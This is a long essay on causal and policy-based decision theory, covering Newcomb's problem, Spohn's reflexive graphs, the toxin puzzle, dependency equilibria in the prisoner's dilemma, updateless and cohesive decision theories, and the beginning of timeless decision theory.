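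NP1* is Eells's graph, and Spohn accepts Eells's argument that an agent in that situation should take both boxes. In NP2*, the decision T replaces the hidden cause N. The arrows are the same as in the disposition graph we began with, so the earlier figures still apply. Deciding on one box is worth $990,000, and deciding on two is worth $11,000.

The standard causal theorist could object to the disposition graph that an agent at the boxes isn't choosing her character, which she acquired long ago. Calling the upstream node a decision answers this objection, because the agent does choose her decision. The theorist can still object that the decision comes too late for the predictor to have noticed it, and most of the resistance to Spohn is based on this objection.

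Spohn claims that the starred graphs show the same decision as the unstarred ones, but in more detail. Leaving out N and T reduces NP1* to NP1, and leaving out T reduces NP2* to NP2. If he is right, the strange arrow in NP2 appears only because the common cause has been left out. Most of his paper is about making this claim precise.

### Acts without probabilities or causes

Spohn wants to justify one-boxing within causal decision theory. He takes two principles to define the theory, at least for versions that use only ordinary probabilities.

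One is that an agent's decision model contains no probabilities for the acts she is deciding between. She may well believe that she will take one box, but she believes it because she has decided to, so the belief can't help her decide. The other is that acts have no causes in the model. This follows from the first, because an arrow into an act A would require a factor P(A | parents of A), which is a probability for an act.

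The model therefore has a separate distribution over the other variables for each act a, rather than a single joint distribution. Each is the product of factors that remains after the intervention do(A = a).

But both principles look false of real agents. People make plans in which their acts depend on what they find out, and in such a plan the act has causes. They also predict their own behaviour, as they do other people's. Someone who always brushes her teeth before bed can be fairly sure that she will do it tonight. Spohn accepts both points and responds with a larger kind of model, which he calls reflexive because it includes the agent's own decisions. Every act in a reflexive graph has exactly one parent, a decision, and every decision has at least one act among its effects.

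Spohn places no further restrictions on these graphs. A single decision may govern several acts, since we sometimes settle a whole course of action at once. It need not come just before the act, since people choose their holidays months ahead. It may also have effects other than acts, such as the facial expressions and gestures from which others read our intentions. He says that his whole argument depends on the possibility of such side effects; without them, there would be no arrow from T to M.

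A reflexive model does assign probabilities to acts, so it seems to break both principles. Two further conditions are meant to restore them. The self-knowledge condition, which Spohn takes from Eells, requires the agent to be certain of her present state of mind:

P(T = t₀) = 1, where t₀ is the state she is actually in

Taken alone, this condition would defeat the argument for one-boxing. In NP2*, as in Eells's graph, T screens off the act from the prediction. An agent who is certain that she has decided on one box thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If she then took both boxes, the probability would still be 0.99, and she would be $1,000 richer. Eells's argument for two-boxing therefore works as well in Spohn's graph as in his own, provided the agent treats her decision as given and asks what to do next.

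The other condition, which Spohn calls truncated reduction, prevents this. It requires the agent to calculate with a smaller model, made by deleting T from the reflexive model, along with her certainty about T and everything that follows from that certainty. Spohn's reason is the one he gave for excluding probabilities for acts. The agent's knowledge that she has decided on one box is a product of the decision, so it can't be among the grounds for it. In the smaller model the act again has neither a probability nor a cause, so both principles hold.

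That is a good reason while she is still deciding. It is less clear why she should keep ignoring what she knows about her decision once she has made it. Spohn would say that by then she has nothing left to decide.

### Deleting the decision from the graph

Spohn has a general rule for removing a variable from a causal graph. Arrows that don't touch the variable stay as they are. If the variable carried an influence from Y to Z, an arrow from Y to Z replaces the chain. If it was a common cause of Y and Z, an arrow runs from the earlier of the two to the later. A rarer third case can't arise in Newcomb's problem. Spohn proves that the probabilities of the remaining variables always fit the resulting graph, or one with fewer arrows. So an arrow in a small graph need not stand for direct causation, because a larger graph may show an intermediate step or a common cause in its place.

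NP2* without the payoff has three nodes:

```
          T   decision
         / \
        v   v
  act  A     M   prediction
```

Suppose the agent is as likely to decide on one box as on two, and always does what she decides. If we add up the probabilities over both values of T, what remains is a table for A and M:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Two boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

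The act and the prediction are still strongly correlated, so the two-node graph needs an arrow between them. We can't read its direction from the table, because P(A) × P(M | A) and P(M) × P(A | M) give the same four numbers. But the direction matters a great deal in the next step, truncation, which removes any arrow into the act together with the factor for the act.

If the arrow is M → A, truncation removes it. P(M = full) is then 0.5 for both acts, so the expected value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking two.

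If the arrow is A → M, it remains in the graph. P(M = full | A = one) is still 0.99 and P(M = full | A = two) is still 0.01, so the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

The prediction is earlier than the act, so the general rule would give M → A and recommend two boxes. Spohn changes the rule for cases where the deleted variable is the agent's present decision. Every new arrow between an act and a side effect of the decision must then start at the act, even if the side effect came first. This gives A → M, and therefore NP2. In the early-decision graph of the toxin puzzle, it gives an arrow from the drinking at noon to the reading at midnight. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", which indicates that the act and the earlier event have a common cause.

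Spohn supports the change with a case in which the predictor reads the agent's decision as before but fills the box only after she has acted. T still causes A and M separately, so the causal structure is the same. Yet under the unmodified rule, the graph would now include A → M, and the recommendation would switch from two boxes to one. Spohn thinks that the timing of a side effect should make no such difference, and that drawing an arrow from the act to every side effect is the only way to treat them all alike while keeping the information about their common cause.

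A standard causal theorist can agree about timing and still reject the modified rule by truncating the graph before reducing it. Cutting T → A in the three-node graph leaves A with no link to M, and deleting T afterwards adds none. The act and the prediction are then independent no matter when the box is filled, and this order of operations also treats all side effects alike. It discards the information about the common cause, but she thinks that information is irrelevant to a choice made at A.

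The technical apparatus shows that someone who evaluates options at T can move to a graph without T and keep her verdict, and it gives the odd arrow in that graph a meaning. It doesn't prove that one-boxing is right. Spohn's summary in the 2003 paper fits this reading. He says that an agent can maximise the expected utility of her decision or of her act, that the two can conflict, and that when they do, only the decision counts. Truncated reduction, as Spohn defines it, is the operation that preserves the decision's verdict in the simpler model. The claim that only the decision counts needs a separate defence.

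Agents often face several decisions in sequence. Spohn leaves open how they should make them, saying that nobody knows the right general rule. Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each involve a single decision, so maximising expected utility in the reduced model is enough.

### Three stories about smoking

Spohn compares three accounts of why smokers get lung cancer to show when the decision's side effects matter. In the first, which is the true one, smoking causes cancer, and this is why people shouldn't smoke. In the second, from the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. This account has the structure of NP1*, and an agent who wants to smoke should do so. In the third, Spohn's own variant, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't pass through smoking. The desire is then a common cause of smoking and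 cancer, as T is a common cause of the act and the prediction in NP2*. Spohn concludes that a rational agent who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

The gene and the desire both lie upstream of the act, but Spohn changes the advice only for the desire, because it belongs to the state of mind from which she decides. He still calls the theory causal for the same reason. He gives weight to an act's evidence about things it doesn't influence only when that evidence comes from an effect of the decision, and he wouldn't advise a person with the gene to abstain. Every arrow in the reflexive graph is also an ordinary causal arrow. He adds that two-boxing can't define causal decision theory, since Eells recommends it as an evidential theorist. Whether these reasons justify calling Spohn's theory causal is disputed.

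The third story is less convincing than it first looks, because someone who wants a cigarette can decide not to have one and still want it. If the desire causes the cancer, she has already run the risk, and abstaining only deprives her of the pleasure. Spohn's advice suits an agent whose desires adjust as soon as she sees what they lead to. His variable T combines beliefs, desires and the decision they produce, and the agent controls these to very different degrees. Combining them matters less in Newcomb's problem, because the agent wants money whichever way she decides. A predictor who can tell one-boxers from two-boxers must therefore be responding to something else in T.

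### Whether she had already decided

In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem nobody does. The agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, and only begin to deliberate then. An opponent will say that her decision comes after the prediction and can't have caused it, so NP2* is false of her. Spohn concedes that this may be a weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only one and that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't share it.

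Spohn replies that she can begin deliberating late without deciding late. Perhaps she was committed to one box all along, and discovers this when she thinks about it. Most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa, although they have never considered the question. In the same way, Spohn says, we often find on reflection that our minds were already made up. The predictor has seen her behave rationally on many other occasions and infers that she will do what rationality requires on this one, so he doesn't need to have watched her think about boxes.

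The polar bear case works because the person's other beliefs fix her answer before anyone asks. For Spohn, the agent's rationality likewise fixes her answer about the boxes. But this makes her a one-boxer only if rationality requires one-boxing. Suppose it requires two-boxing. Then a rational agent has been committed to two boxes all along, the predictor has inferred this from her general conduct, and the opaque box is empty. That story is as coherent as Spohn's, although she ends up with only $1,000. So the idea of a standing commitment explains how a rational one-boxer could have influenced the prediction, but it gives no independent reason to think that rational agents are one-boxers.

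Spohn could also argue that the agent should place her decision early because an early decision has the higher expected utility. This is persuasive for the toxin puzzle, because midnight has not yet come when she receives the offer. But when she faces Newcomb's boxes, whether she decided before the prediction is already settled, and the money she would gain from having done so is no evidence that she did. In a dialogue in the 2003 paper, a sceptic makes a related complaint that the players in the prisoner's dilemma seem to choose their beliefs for the sake of the payoff. Spohn denies this, replying that the players believe in their common rationality and that this belief has consequences. For Newcomb's problem, that answer leads back to the question of what rationality requires.

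The sceptic in the dialogue also raises a simpler objection. Even if the agent decided early to drink the toxin, she can decide again at noon, and she would then be better off not drinking it. Spohn's spokesman answers, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't." He admits that abstaining maximises expected utility for someone who decides at noon, while drinking maximises it for someone who decided before midnight. He says that the two apply the same theory to differently structured situations. The sceptic then asks how the agent can bind herself without some outside device, such as telling a friend to hand back the $10,000 if she doesn't drink. Spohn thinks this misunderstands commitment, because it treats her rationality as something she has to guard against. In his view, she is committed if she sees that it is rational to be committed, and she only has to guard against weakness.

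An opponent can deny that a past decision has this authority. She can say that yesterday's decision is one more fact for today's agent to consider, and that today's agent has no reason of her own to be sick. Spohn's early decider never raises the question, but that doesn't show what the right answer would be. This is another form of the disagreement over the unity of rationality, since Spohn holds that an act is rational if it carries out a decision that was rational to make.

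In 2003 Spohn claimed less for NP2* than he did later. He called it a picture the agent may have of her situation, but declined to say she should have it, because the problem doesn't explain how the predictor works. Perhaps a cause of her decision also causes the prediction, as Eells thought. Perhaps the predictor has only been lucky, or the agent trusts the effect of her decision too little to justify taking one box.

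With the usual sums, the agent needs very little credence in NP2* for deciding on one box to be better. Let w be her credence that NP2* is correct, and suppose that if it is not, the box is full with probability m whatever she decides. Deciding on one box raises the probability of the million by 0.98 × w and costs $1,000, so it is better whenever w is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. The same threshold applied to an agent's doubt about whether her act was an intervention.

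An agent who thinks Spohn is almost certainly wrong about the predictor should therefore still take one box, provided she evaluates her options at T. If she evaluates them at A, when her decision is already in the past, the second box adds $1,000 on either hypothesis, so she should take both boxes whatever the value of w. Spohn's conclusion depends entirely on where the agent's choice is located, and doubts about how the predictor works hardly affect it.

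### The prisoner's dilemma

Spohn first developed these ideas in order to defend cooperation between strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma two players, Ann and Bob, choose independently whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, are these, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

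If Ann treats the probability c that Bob cooperates as fixed, cooperating is worth 2c to her and defecting is worth 1 + 2c, so defecting is better by 1 for every c. The same holds for Bob, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Spohn regards the dilemma as a two-sided Newcomb problem, in which each player is both an agent and the other's predictor.

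He proposes a different kind of equilibrium, which allows the players' acts to be correlated. Take a joint probability distribution over the pairs of acts. It is a dependency equilibrium if every act a that Ann performs with positive probability satisfies

Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

for each alternative a′, where the sums run over Bob's acts b and u is Ann's payoff, and if the corresponding condition holds for Bob. Each player conditions on her own act, as an evidential agent would. When an act has probability zero, Spohn approaches the distribution through others that give every pair of acts a small positive probability, and takes the limit.

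Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so joint defection still qualifies. But many other distributions do as well. In one family, each player cooperates with probability x. The chance that the other player cooperates is (1 + x)/2 given that one cooperates oneself, and x/2 given that one defects. The two acts are then equally good for Ann:

Cooperate: 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x

Defect: 3 × x/2 + 1 × (1 − x/2) = 1 + x

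If x is 0.5, both players expect 1.5. As x rises to 1, the distribution approaches certain joint cooperation, where both get 2, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player. Robert Aumann's older correlated equilibrium also lets the players' acts depend on each other, but a player who considers deviating assumes that the dependence no longer holds. Joint defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

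Spohn explains the correlation between Ann's and Bob's acts by their causes, which are the players' decisions. He gave the same explanation for NP2, and here it is his answer to the objection that each act would have to influence the other.

```
  Ann's decision <---> Bob's decision
        |                    |
        v                    v
    Ann's act            Bob's act
```

The double arrow would be a causal loop if the two decisions were momentary events. Spohn treats them as states that last for a while, so influence can pass back and forth between them. The later paper *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* defends the same idea against game theorists who treat each choice as an intervention and infer that the choices can't have a common cause.

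For players who have met or can signal to each other, the double arrow represents a familiar kind of connection. But the prisoners in the original story are in separate cells and can't communicate. Spohn admits that one may delete the arrow for them, and that both should then defect. He maintains that one may also keep it, because each can work out what rationality requires and knows that the other can too. When the sceptic in his dialogue doubts this, Spohn's spokesman asks why people shouldn't be entangled if photons can be. This causal account is much weaker than the one for the toxin puzzle, where a scanner physically reads the decision, because two people can reason alike without either one's decision affecting the other's.

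Spohn considers a related argument, the mirror principle, which holds that people in the same situation act in the same way. If Ann and Bob accept it, only joint cooperation and joint defection are possible, and joint cooperation is better for both. He agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument reaches it too quickly, since two players who both defect also mirror each other. He also doubts that the argument applies to games where the players' positions differ, whereas the definition of a dependency equilibrium doesn't require symmetry.

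The sceptic's last objection is that either player can break the link. Ann may be entangled with Bob, notice that she would do better by defecting, and defect. Spohn calls this the hardest question of all. He says that an agent who abandons her commitment in the toxin puzzle loses the reward, because she wasn't fully decided early enough to earn it. But if Ann breaks a commitment to Bob, she harms Bob and apparently not herself. Spohn suggests that breaking a joint commitment might also be individually irrational, but he doesn't show that it is. He claims only that cooperation is a rational possibility in a single game. Even that would matter for a series of games of known length, where the standard argument for constant defection relies on the premise that both players must defect in the last round.

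## Choosing a policy instead of an act

In the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, Spohn's agent makes one decision, which settles one act. An agent who learns something before she acts may want to do different things depending on what she learns. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. If we place the decision node at her policy, she can choose how to respond to evidence without taking into account the evidence she already has. This changes the advice when she can see into both boxes, but not in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she sees nothing relevant before she chooses.

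### A mechanism for every variable

A mechanised causal graph gives every variable an upstream node like the disposition N in the first graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) uses such graphs to study games with several players, and MacDermott and colleagues use them to compare decision theories.

The variables we have used so far, such as the act and the payoff, are the object-level variables. Each object-level variable V has exactly one extra parent, its mechanism, and the value of the mechanism sets the distribution P(V | object-level parents of V). The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. When she has only one decision to make, this rule is her whole policy. Write Π for the policy and Θ for the mechanism of the prediction:

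```
  policy  Π ------> Θ   predictor's mechanism
          |         |
          v         v
     act  A         M   prediction, hence the million
           \       /
            v     v
               U   dollars
```

The payoff has a mechanism too, but it plays no part in the argument, so the graph omits it. The joint distribution is

P(Π, Θ, A, M, U) = P(Π) × P(Θ | Π) × P(A | Π) × P(M | Θ) × P(U | A, M)

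Here Π has the values one and two. Θ is the probability that the predictor fills the box, which is 0.99 if Π = one and 0.01 if Π = two. The arrow from Π to Θ represents the predictor's study of the agent. Intervening on Π therefore gives the same figures as intervening on N did, and again favors taking one box.

Pearl's variable F was also an extra parent of the act, but it led to two-boxing because, unlike Π, it did not influence the prediction. Adding a parent can therefore lead to either theory's advice, depending on what else the parent influences.

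In a game, each player may choose a policy based on the other players' policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes that the arrows between mechanisms may then form a cycle, even if the object-level graph has none. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such cycles by modelling the world from one agent's point of view.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose that both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. He is still right 99% of the time. Because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts, the graph needs one more arrow, from M to A:

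```
  policy  Π ------> Θ   predictor's mechanism
          |         |
          v         v
     act  A <------ M   prediction, which she can see
           \       /
            v     v
               U   dollars
```

If the agent sees the million, her act can't give her any further evidence about it. An evidential agent who conditions on what she sees gets

E[U | A = one, M = full] = $1,000,000

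E[U | A = two, M = full] = $1,001,000

A causal agent, who replaces A with do(A), gets the same figures. If the box is empty, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000. Both agents therefore take both boxes whatever they see. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper used a case of this kind against evidential theorists who argue that their theory must be better because its followers get rich. With transparent boxes, evidential agents end up as poor as causal ones.

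A policy has to cover both a full box and an empty one, so there are four to choose from. Their expected payoffs before the predictor acts are:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take two | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | $990,000 |
| take two | take two | $11,000 |
| take two | take one | $10,010 |

The agent who follows the best policy finds a full box 99% of the time and leaves the $1,000. She takes the $1,000 in the remaining 1% of cases, when the predictor has made a mistake:

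0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

An agent who always takes both boxes usually finds only the $1,000, but gets everything if the predictor makes a mistake:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

MacDermott and colleagues give the same totals, although their note prints $1,000,000 in the last term, which would make the sum $10,990.

Before the prediction, a causal or an evidential agent would choose to commit to taking only one box if she finds it full. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she can do just as well without being able to commit, provided she is the kind of agent who acts as she would have committed to act. If she first thinks about commitment when she is already looking at the boxes, decides that she would have wanted to commit, and acts accordingly, the predictor will probably have foreseen this and put the million in the box.

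### Moving the decision and ignoring the observation

This reasoning corresponds to choosing the policy π with the highest E[U | do(Π = π)]. The causal agent who sees a full box instead compares acts by E[U | do(A = a), M = full]. MacDermott and colleagues argue that she must both move her decision from the act to the policy and stop conditioning on what she sees if she is to act as she would have committed to beforehand.

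If she chooses a policy but still conditions on the full box, she compares values of E[U | do(Π = π), M = full]. This expectation is $1,001,000 for policies that take both boxes on seeing it full and $1,000,000 for policies that take one. A policy of taking both boxes makes a full box unlikely, but the expectation leaves this out because it covers only cases where the box is full. Her policy still influences Θ, but Θ affects her payoff only through M, which she holds fixed.

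If she ignores the observation but leaves the decision at A, the intervention removes both arrows into A. The box is then full with some probability m that doesn't depend on her act, so the original argument for two-boxing applies again.

| | Conditioning on M = full | Ignoring M |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing A | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000: two boxes | $1,000,000 × m, or $1,000 more: two boxes |
| Choosing Π | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000: two boxes | $990,010 or $11,000: one box |

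The table is for causal agents. For an evidential agent, ignoring the observation alone can reverse the advice. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have the best policy in the earlier list or the policy of always taking both boxes. If she disregards what she sees, taking one box is conclusive evidence that the box is full, so it is worth $1,000,000, while taking two is worth about $10,900. But this calculation uses her act as evidence about something she can see directly. It also can't lead her to the best policy, which requires different acts in the two cases.

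MacDermott and colleagues call the combination of both changes "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection", because choosing a policy while still conditioning on one's observations rarely makes a difference. Physical causation is enough to justify one-boxing here, although FDT also counts logical dependence, which matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the prediction must depend on the policy

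The predictor in this version predicts what the agent would do if she saw a full box. If he instead predicted whether she will actually take one box, his prediction would depend on her act, and her act would depend on the prediction she sees. The graph would then contain the cycle A → M → A, but causal graphs are acyclic by definition.

The cycle reflects a contradiction in the story. An agent could resolve to take both boxes if the second is full and one box if it is empty. She would then prove any prediction wrong, so the predictor can't be 99% accurate about her. The contradiction remains even if the accuracy is only a correlation. The second box would have to be full in 99% of the cases where she takes one box, but she takes one box only when the second is empty.

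The contradiction disappears if M depends on Π. We can combine any distribution P(M | Π) with any distribution P(A | M, Π), because the predictor responds to the agent's policy, and the policy already specifies how she responds to him. The contrary agent then doesn't make him less accurate. Her policy is the worst in the list, worth $10,010.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, keeps the plain prediction and bars contrary agents from playing. Either prediction comes true for agents who will take one box if it is full and two if it is empty, so Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves their box empty. Their policy, which was worth $990,010, is now worth about $1,000, and only an agent who would take one box even if she saw it empty can expect the million. So which policy is best in advance depends on exactly what the predictor predicts.

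### What a policy node represents

If the arrows out of Π stand for physical causes, Π must stand for something physical. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based causal decision theory and explains what this might be. The thesis defines a policy as a function from decision problems to acts. In a problem D, the policy node has a value for each act a, meaning "be the kind of agent that in D takes a", and the agent always does what her policy prescribes. With o for an outcome, the expected utility of an act is

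EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(Π = takes a in D)) × U(o)

The theory still ranks acts, but it ranks them by what would follow from being an agent who performs them. Barnett believes it is probably equivalent to Spohn's theory but easier to apply, because each value of the node specifies the act it leads to.

Barnett identifies the node with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin, as long as that writing led causally to the running system. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. In a deterministic universe, the initial state also fixes what the agent will do, but it doesn't implement her decision procedure. Barnett adds that an agent can control her source code without controlling the person who wrote it.

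An agent's history affects the advice it gets. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. The policy node is the writing on the whiteboard, so intervening on it changes what both machines do. If the professor instead only asks the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm, then each machine's policy node is its own student's design, and intervening on one design doesn't affect the other machine.

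Barnett's account makes one-boxing depend on how the predictor works. In the thesis's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may base his prediction on a gene. If the gene influences the agent's decision procedure without implementing it, the gene lies upstream of Π. Intervening on Π then doesn't change the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. The same is true if the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, as in a variant that Meacham describes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) argues more generally that the policy CDT favours in advance depends on the vantage point and on how the predictor makes his prediction. Barnett admits, in discussing the smoking lesion, that the line between an influence on a policy and a part of it seems worryingly arbitrary.

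It also matters how much a policy includes. In a case that Barnett adapts from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year, but she doesn't know whether she did. If p is her credence that she did, signing up is worth

$50 × p − $50 × (1 − p) = $100 × p − $50

She should sign up only if the probability p that she preregistered is at least 0.5. But last year the best plan was to preregister and then sign up, and an agent who carried out that plan would sign up however small p was. Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they differ in the act the agent is choosing now. p is then the same under every policy she considers. Barnett's reason is that an agent who is truly uncertain about a past act can't count it as part of the policy she controls.

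### Meacham's comprehensive strategies

Meacham's version of the theory includes far more in a policy. He describes a decision problem by the agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every such problem. The agent ranks strategies by their cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The terms ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities, and the colon can stand for either evidential or causal dependence. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem.

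Meacham developed cohesive decision theory in reply to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who excuse standard decision theory when it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but accepting infinitely many pieces gets her expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would face a different problem, and that we still need good advice for an Eve who can't. Cohesive decision theory allows her to stop after some finite number of pieces. This case has no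 predictor, so the advantages of choosing a whole strategy aren't limited to Newcomb's problem.

The two theories differ in how much evidence the agent sets aside. Barnett's agent ignores what she observed after her policy was fixed and before she acts. Meacham suggests that his agent's initial credences might be those she ought to have with no evidence at all, in which case she sets aside everything she has learned. What she has learned still affects her act, because a strategy assigns different acts to agents with different credences. One objection is that she should do what is reasonable by her current credences. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way.

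Barnett objects that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time, and that having less evidence is no substitute. This seems right for the causal version of Meacham's rule. When the second box is opaque, the agent has not seen its contents, so she has no observation of them to disregard. The rule recommends one-boxing only if her strategy is also a cause of the prediction.

A comprehensive strategy also has consequences in problems the agent isn't facing. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a demon who offers the usual two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, so one-boxers in the original problem get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If the demon and the predictor never err, and an agent will meet exactly one of them, being a one-boxer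 is better only if the probability of meeting the demon is below 999/1,999, or just under half. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either problem is more likely. A reader of his post replied that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while such demons are rare.

Meacham's agent has to consider the demon even when she knows she is facing the original predictor, because she evaluates strategies by her initial credences. Barnett's policies concern only the problem the agent is facing, so the demon is irrelevant to evaluating them. But an agent usually learns which problem she is facing after her policy is fixed, and it isn't obvious why she may use that information if she has to ignore what she sees in the boxes.

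Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory also gives an awkward result for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go. Meacham's rule does not account for the likelihood that she will fail to follow that strategy, whereas Barnett's treatment of the gym membership allows for the possibility that the agent has already failed to follow the best plan.

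### Giving up money in plain view

An updateless agent who sees both boxes full takes only the $1,000,000, even though she knows she could take $1,001,000. In the ordinary problem, she could defend one-boxing as good evidence that the million she couldn't see was there. Here she can see the million, and she wouldn't lose it by taking the other box as well.

Schwarz accepts, for the sake of argument, that a rational agent who knew about Newcomb's problem in advance would bind herself to take one box if she could. But he thinks she would then have no decision left to make when she reached the boxes, because she would blindly carry out her earlier plan. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box, but she can't rationally decide to take it.

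One can evaluate policies without asking agents to choose them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds a node for the decision theory that an agent follows. He intervenes on this node to work out how well a population would do if everyone followed the same theory, for example as a result of education. The intervention gives each theory a score, while the individual agents still choose acts. A causal theorist can accept $990,010 and $11,000 as scores of this kind but deny that someone facing the boxes should use them to decide what to take.

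Barnett considers a case in which the agent's sacrifice brings her nothing at all. A wealthy psychologist flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $5. If she conditions on tails, she should refuse. If she chooses a policy and ignores the coin, she gets

Pay: 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

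Refuse: $0

Barnett says the agent should pay, but admits to having no compelling argument for it in this case. This advice depends on the coin toss being genuine. If the psychologist kept flipping until he got tails, the agent would face a different problem, and under Barnett's theory she should refuse.

Barnett defends ignoring such observations with a case from Derek Parfit. An agent's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver will take her home if she promises him a large reward, which she can pay only once she gets there. She can't lie convincingly. Once home, a causal or evidential agent will see that paying can only make her poorer. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. The policy-based agent doesn't condition on having reached home. She compares being rescued and paying with being left to die, and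 chooses to pay. The driver can tell that her promise is sincere, so he rescues her. Barnett concludes that ignoring some observations lets an agent give reliable assurances without any special power to bind herself.

A causal theorist can reply that this explains why it is useful to be trustworthy, but doesn't give someone who is already home a reason to pay. Even if we reject that reply, Parfit's case supports some sacrifices better than others. The agent who pays the driver is alive because she is someone who pays, and the agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box almost certainly has her million because she is someone who leaves it. But when the coin has landed tails, the agent's willingness to pay has brought her nothing, and she gives up $5 for a prize she already knows she won't receive.

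## Choosing the output of an algorithm

Barnett's policy node is physical, so two students who independently write the same algorithm give their machines separate policy nodes. But anyone who learns what one machine does with a problem also learns what the other will do. Timeless decision theory and its successor, FDT, represent this connection with a logical node, a variable for the output of the computation both machines run. They place the agent's decision at that node.

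### Where to cut the graph

Pearl's surgery gives the consequences of setting a node, but someone has to pick the node first. In *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) asks which node an agent should set when imagining acting differently, and finds at least three plausible answers.

If the agent sets her action, everything that isn't an effect of the action keeps its old probability, including the predictor's guess. Salamon identifies this approach with CDT, and an agent who reasons this way takes both boxes.

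The agent might instead set the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions, which Salamon calls her "innards". Because the predictor scanned this circuitry before filling the box, the circuitry has arrows to both the prediction and the act, and the agent takes one box. Barnett's policy node is a later version of this idea.

The agent might instead set the output of the abstract computation she carries out. Salamon takes this answer from Yudkowsky. The node for this output has arrows to the agent's act, to the beliefs of anyone who predicts it accurately, and to the acts of similar agents in similar circumstances. The agent again takes one box.

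Setting the innards and setting the output lead to different advice in a prisoner's dilemma where the opponent can't scan the agent's brain. If the agent sets her innards, she cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause her opponent to cooperate. If she sets her algorithm's output, she cooperates whenever she thinks her opponent is likely enough to be running the same algorithm.

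A comment under Salamon's post explains that surgery removes the arrows into the chosen node, so the agent has to treat that node as independent of everything except its effects. If she sets her act, she treats it as unrelated to the predictor's beliefs. If she sets her innards, she treats them as unrelated to her opponent's innards, however alike they are. If she sets the output of her algorithm, she may have to treat it as unrelated to the outputs of similar but not identical algorithms.

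### Timeless decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presents his theory as an extension of causal networks with two additions. One is a node for any computation whose result is uncertain.

His example is a pair of calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, which will both multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor. She hasn't worked out the product, but she knows it is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and she expects both screens to show the same number.

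Both calculators came from one factory, which is an ordinary common cause. But the observer already knows the complete physical state of each machine, and this knowledge should screen off one display from the other. The probability that both show 669,186 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although she actually thinks it is 0.5. A bet that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would be worth $25. Yudkowsky remarks that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. To represent what the observer believes, he adds a node O for the product:

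```
             factory
             /     \
            v       v
   calculator 1   calculator 2
            |       |
            v       v
      screen 1     screen 2
             ^     ^
              \   /
                O   the product of 678 and 987
```

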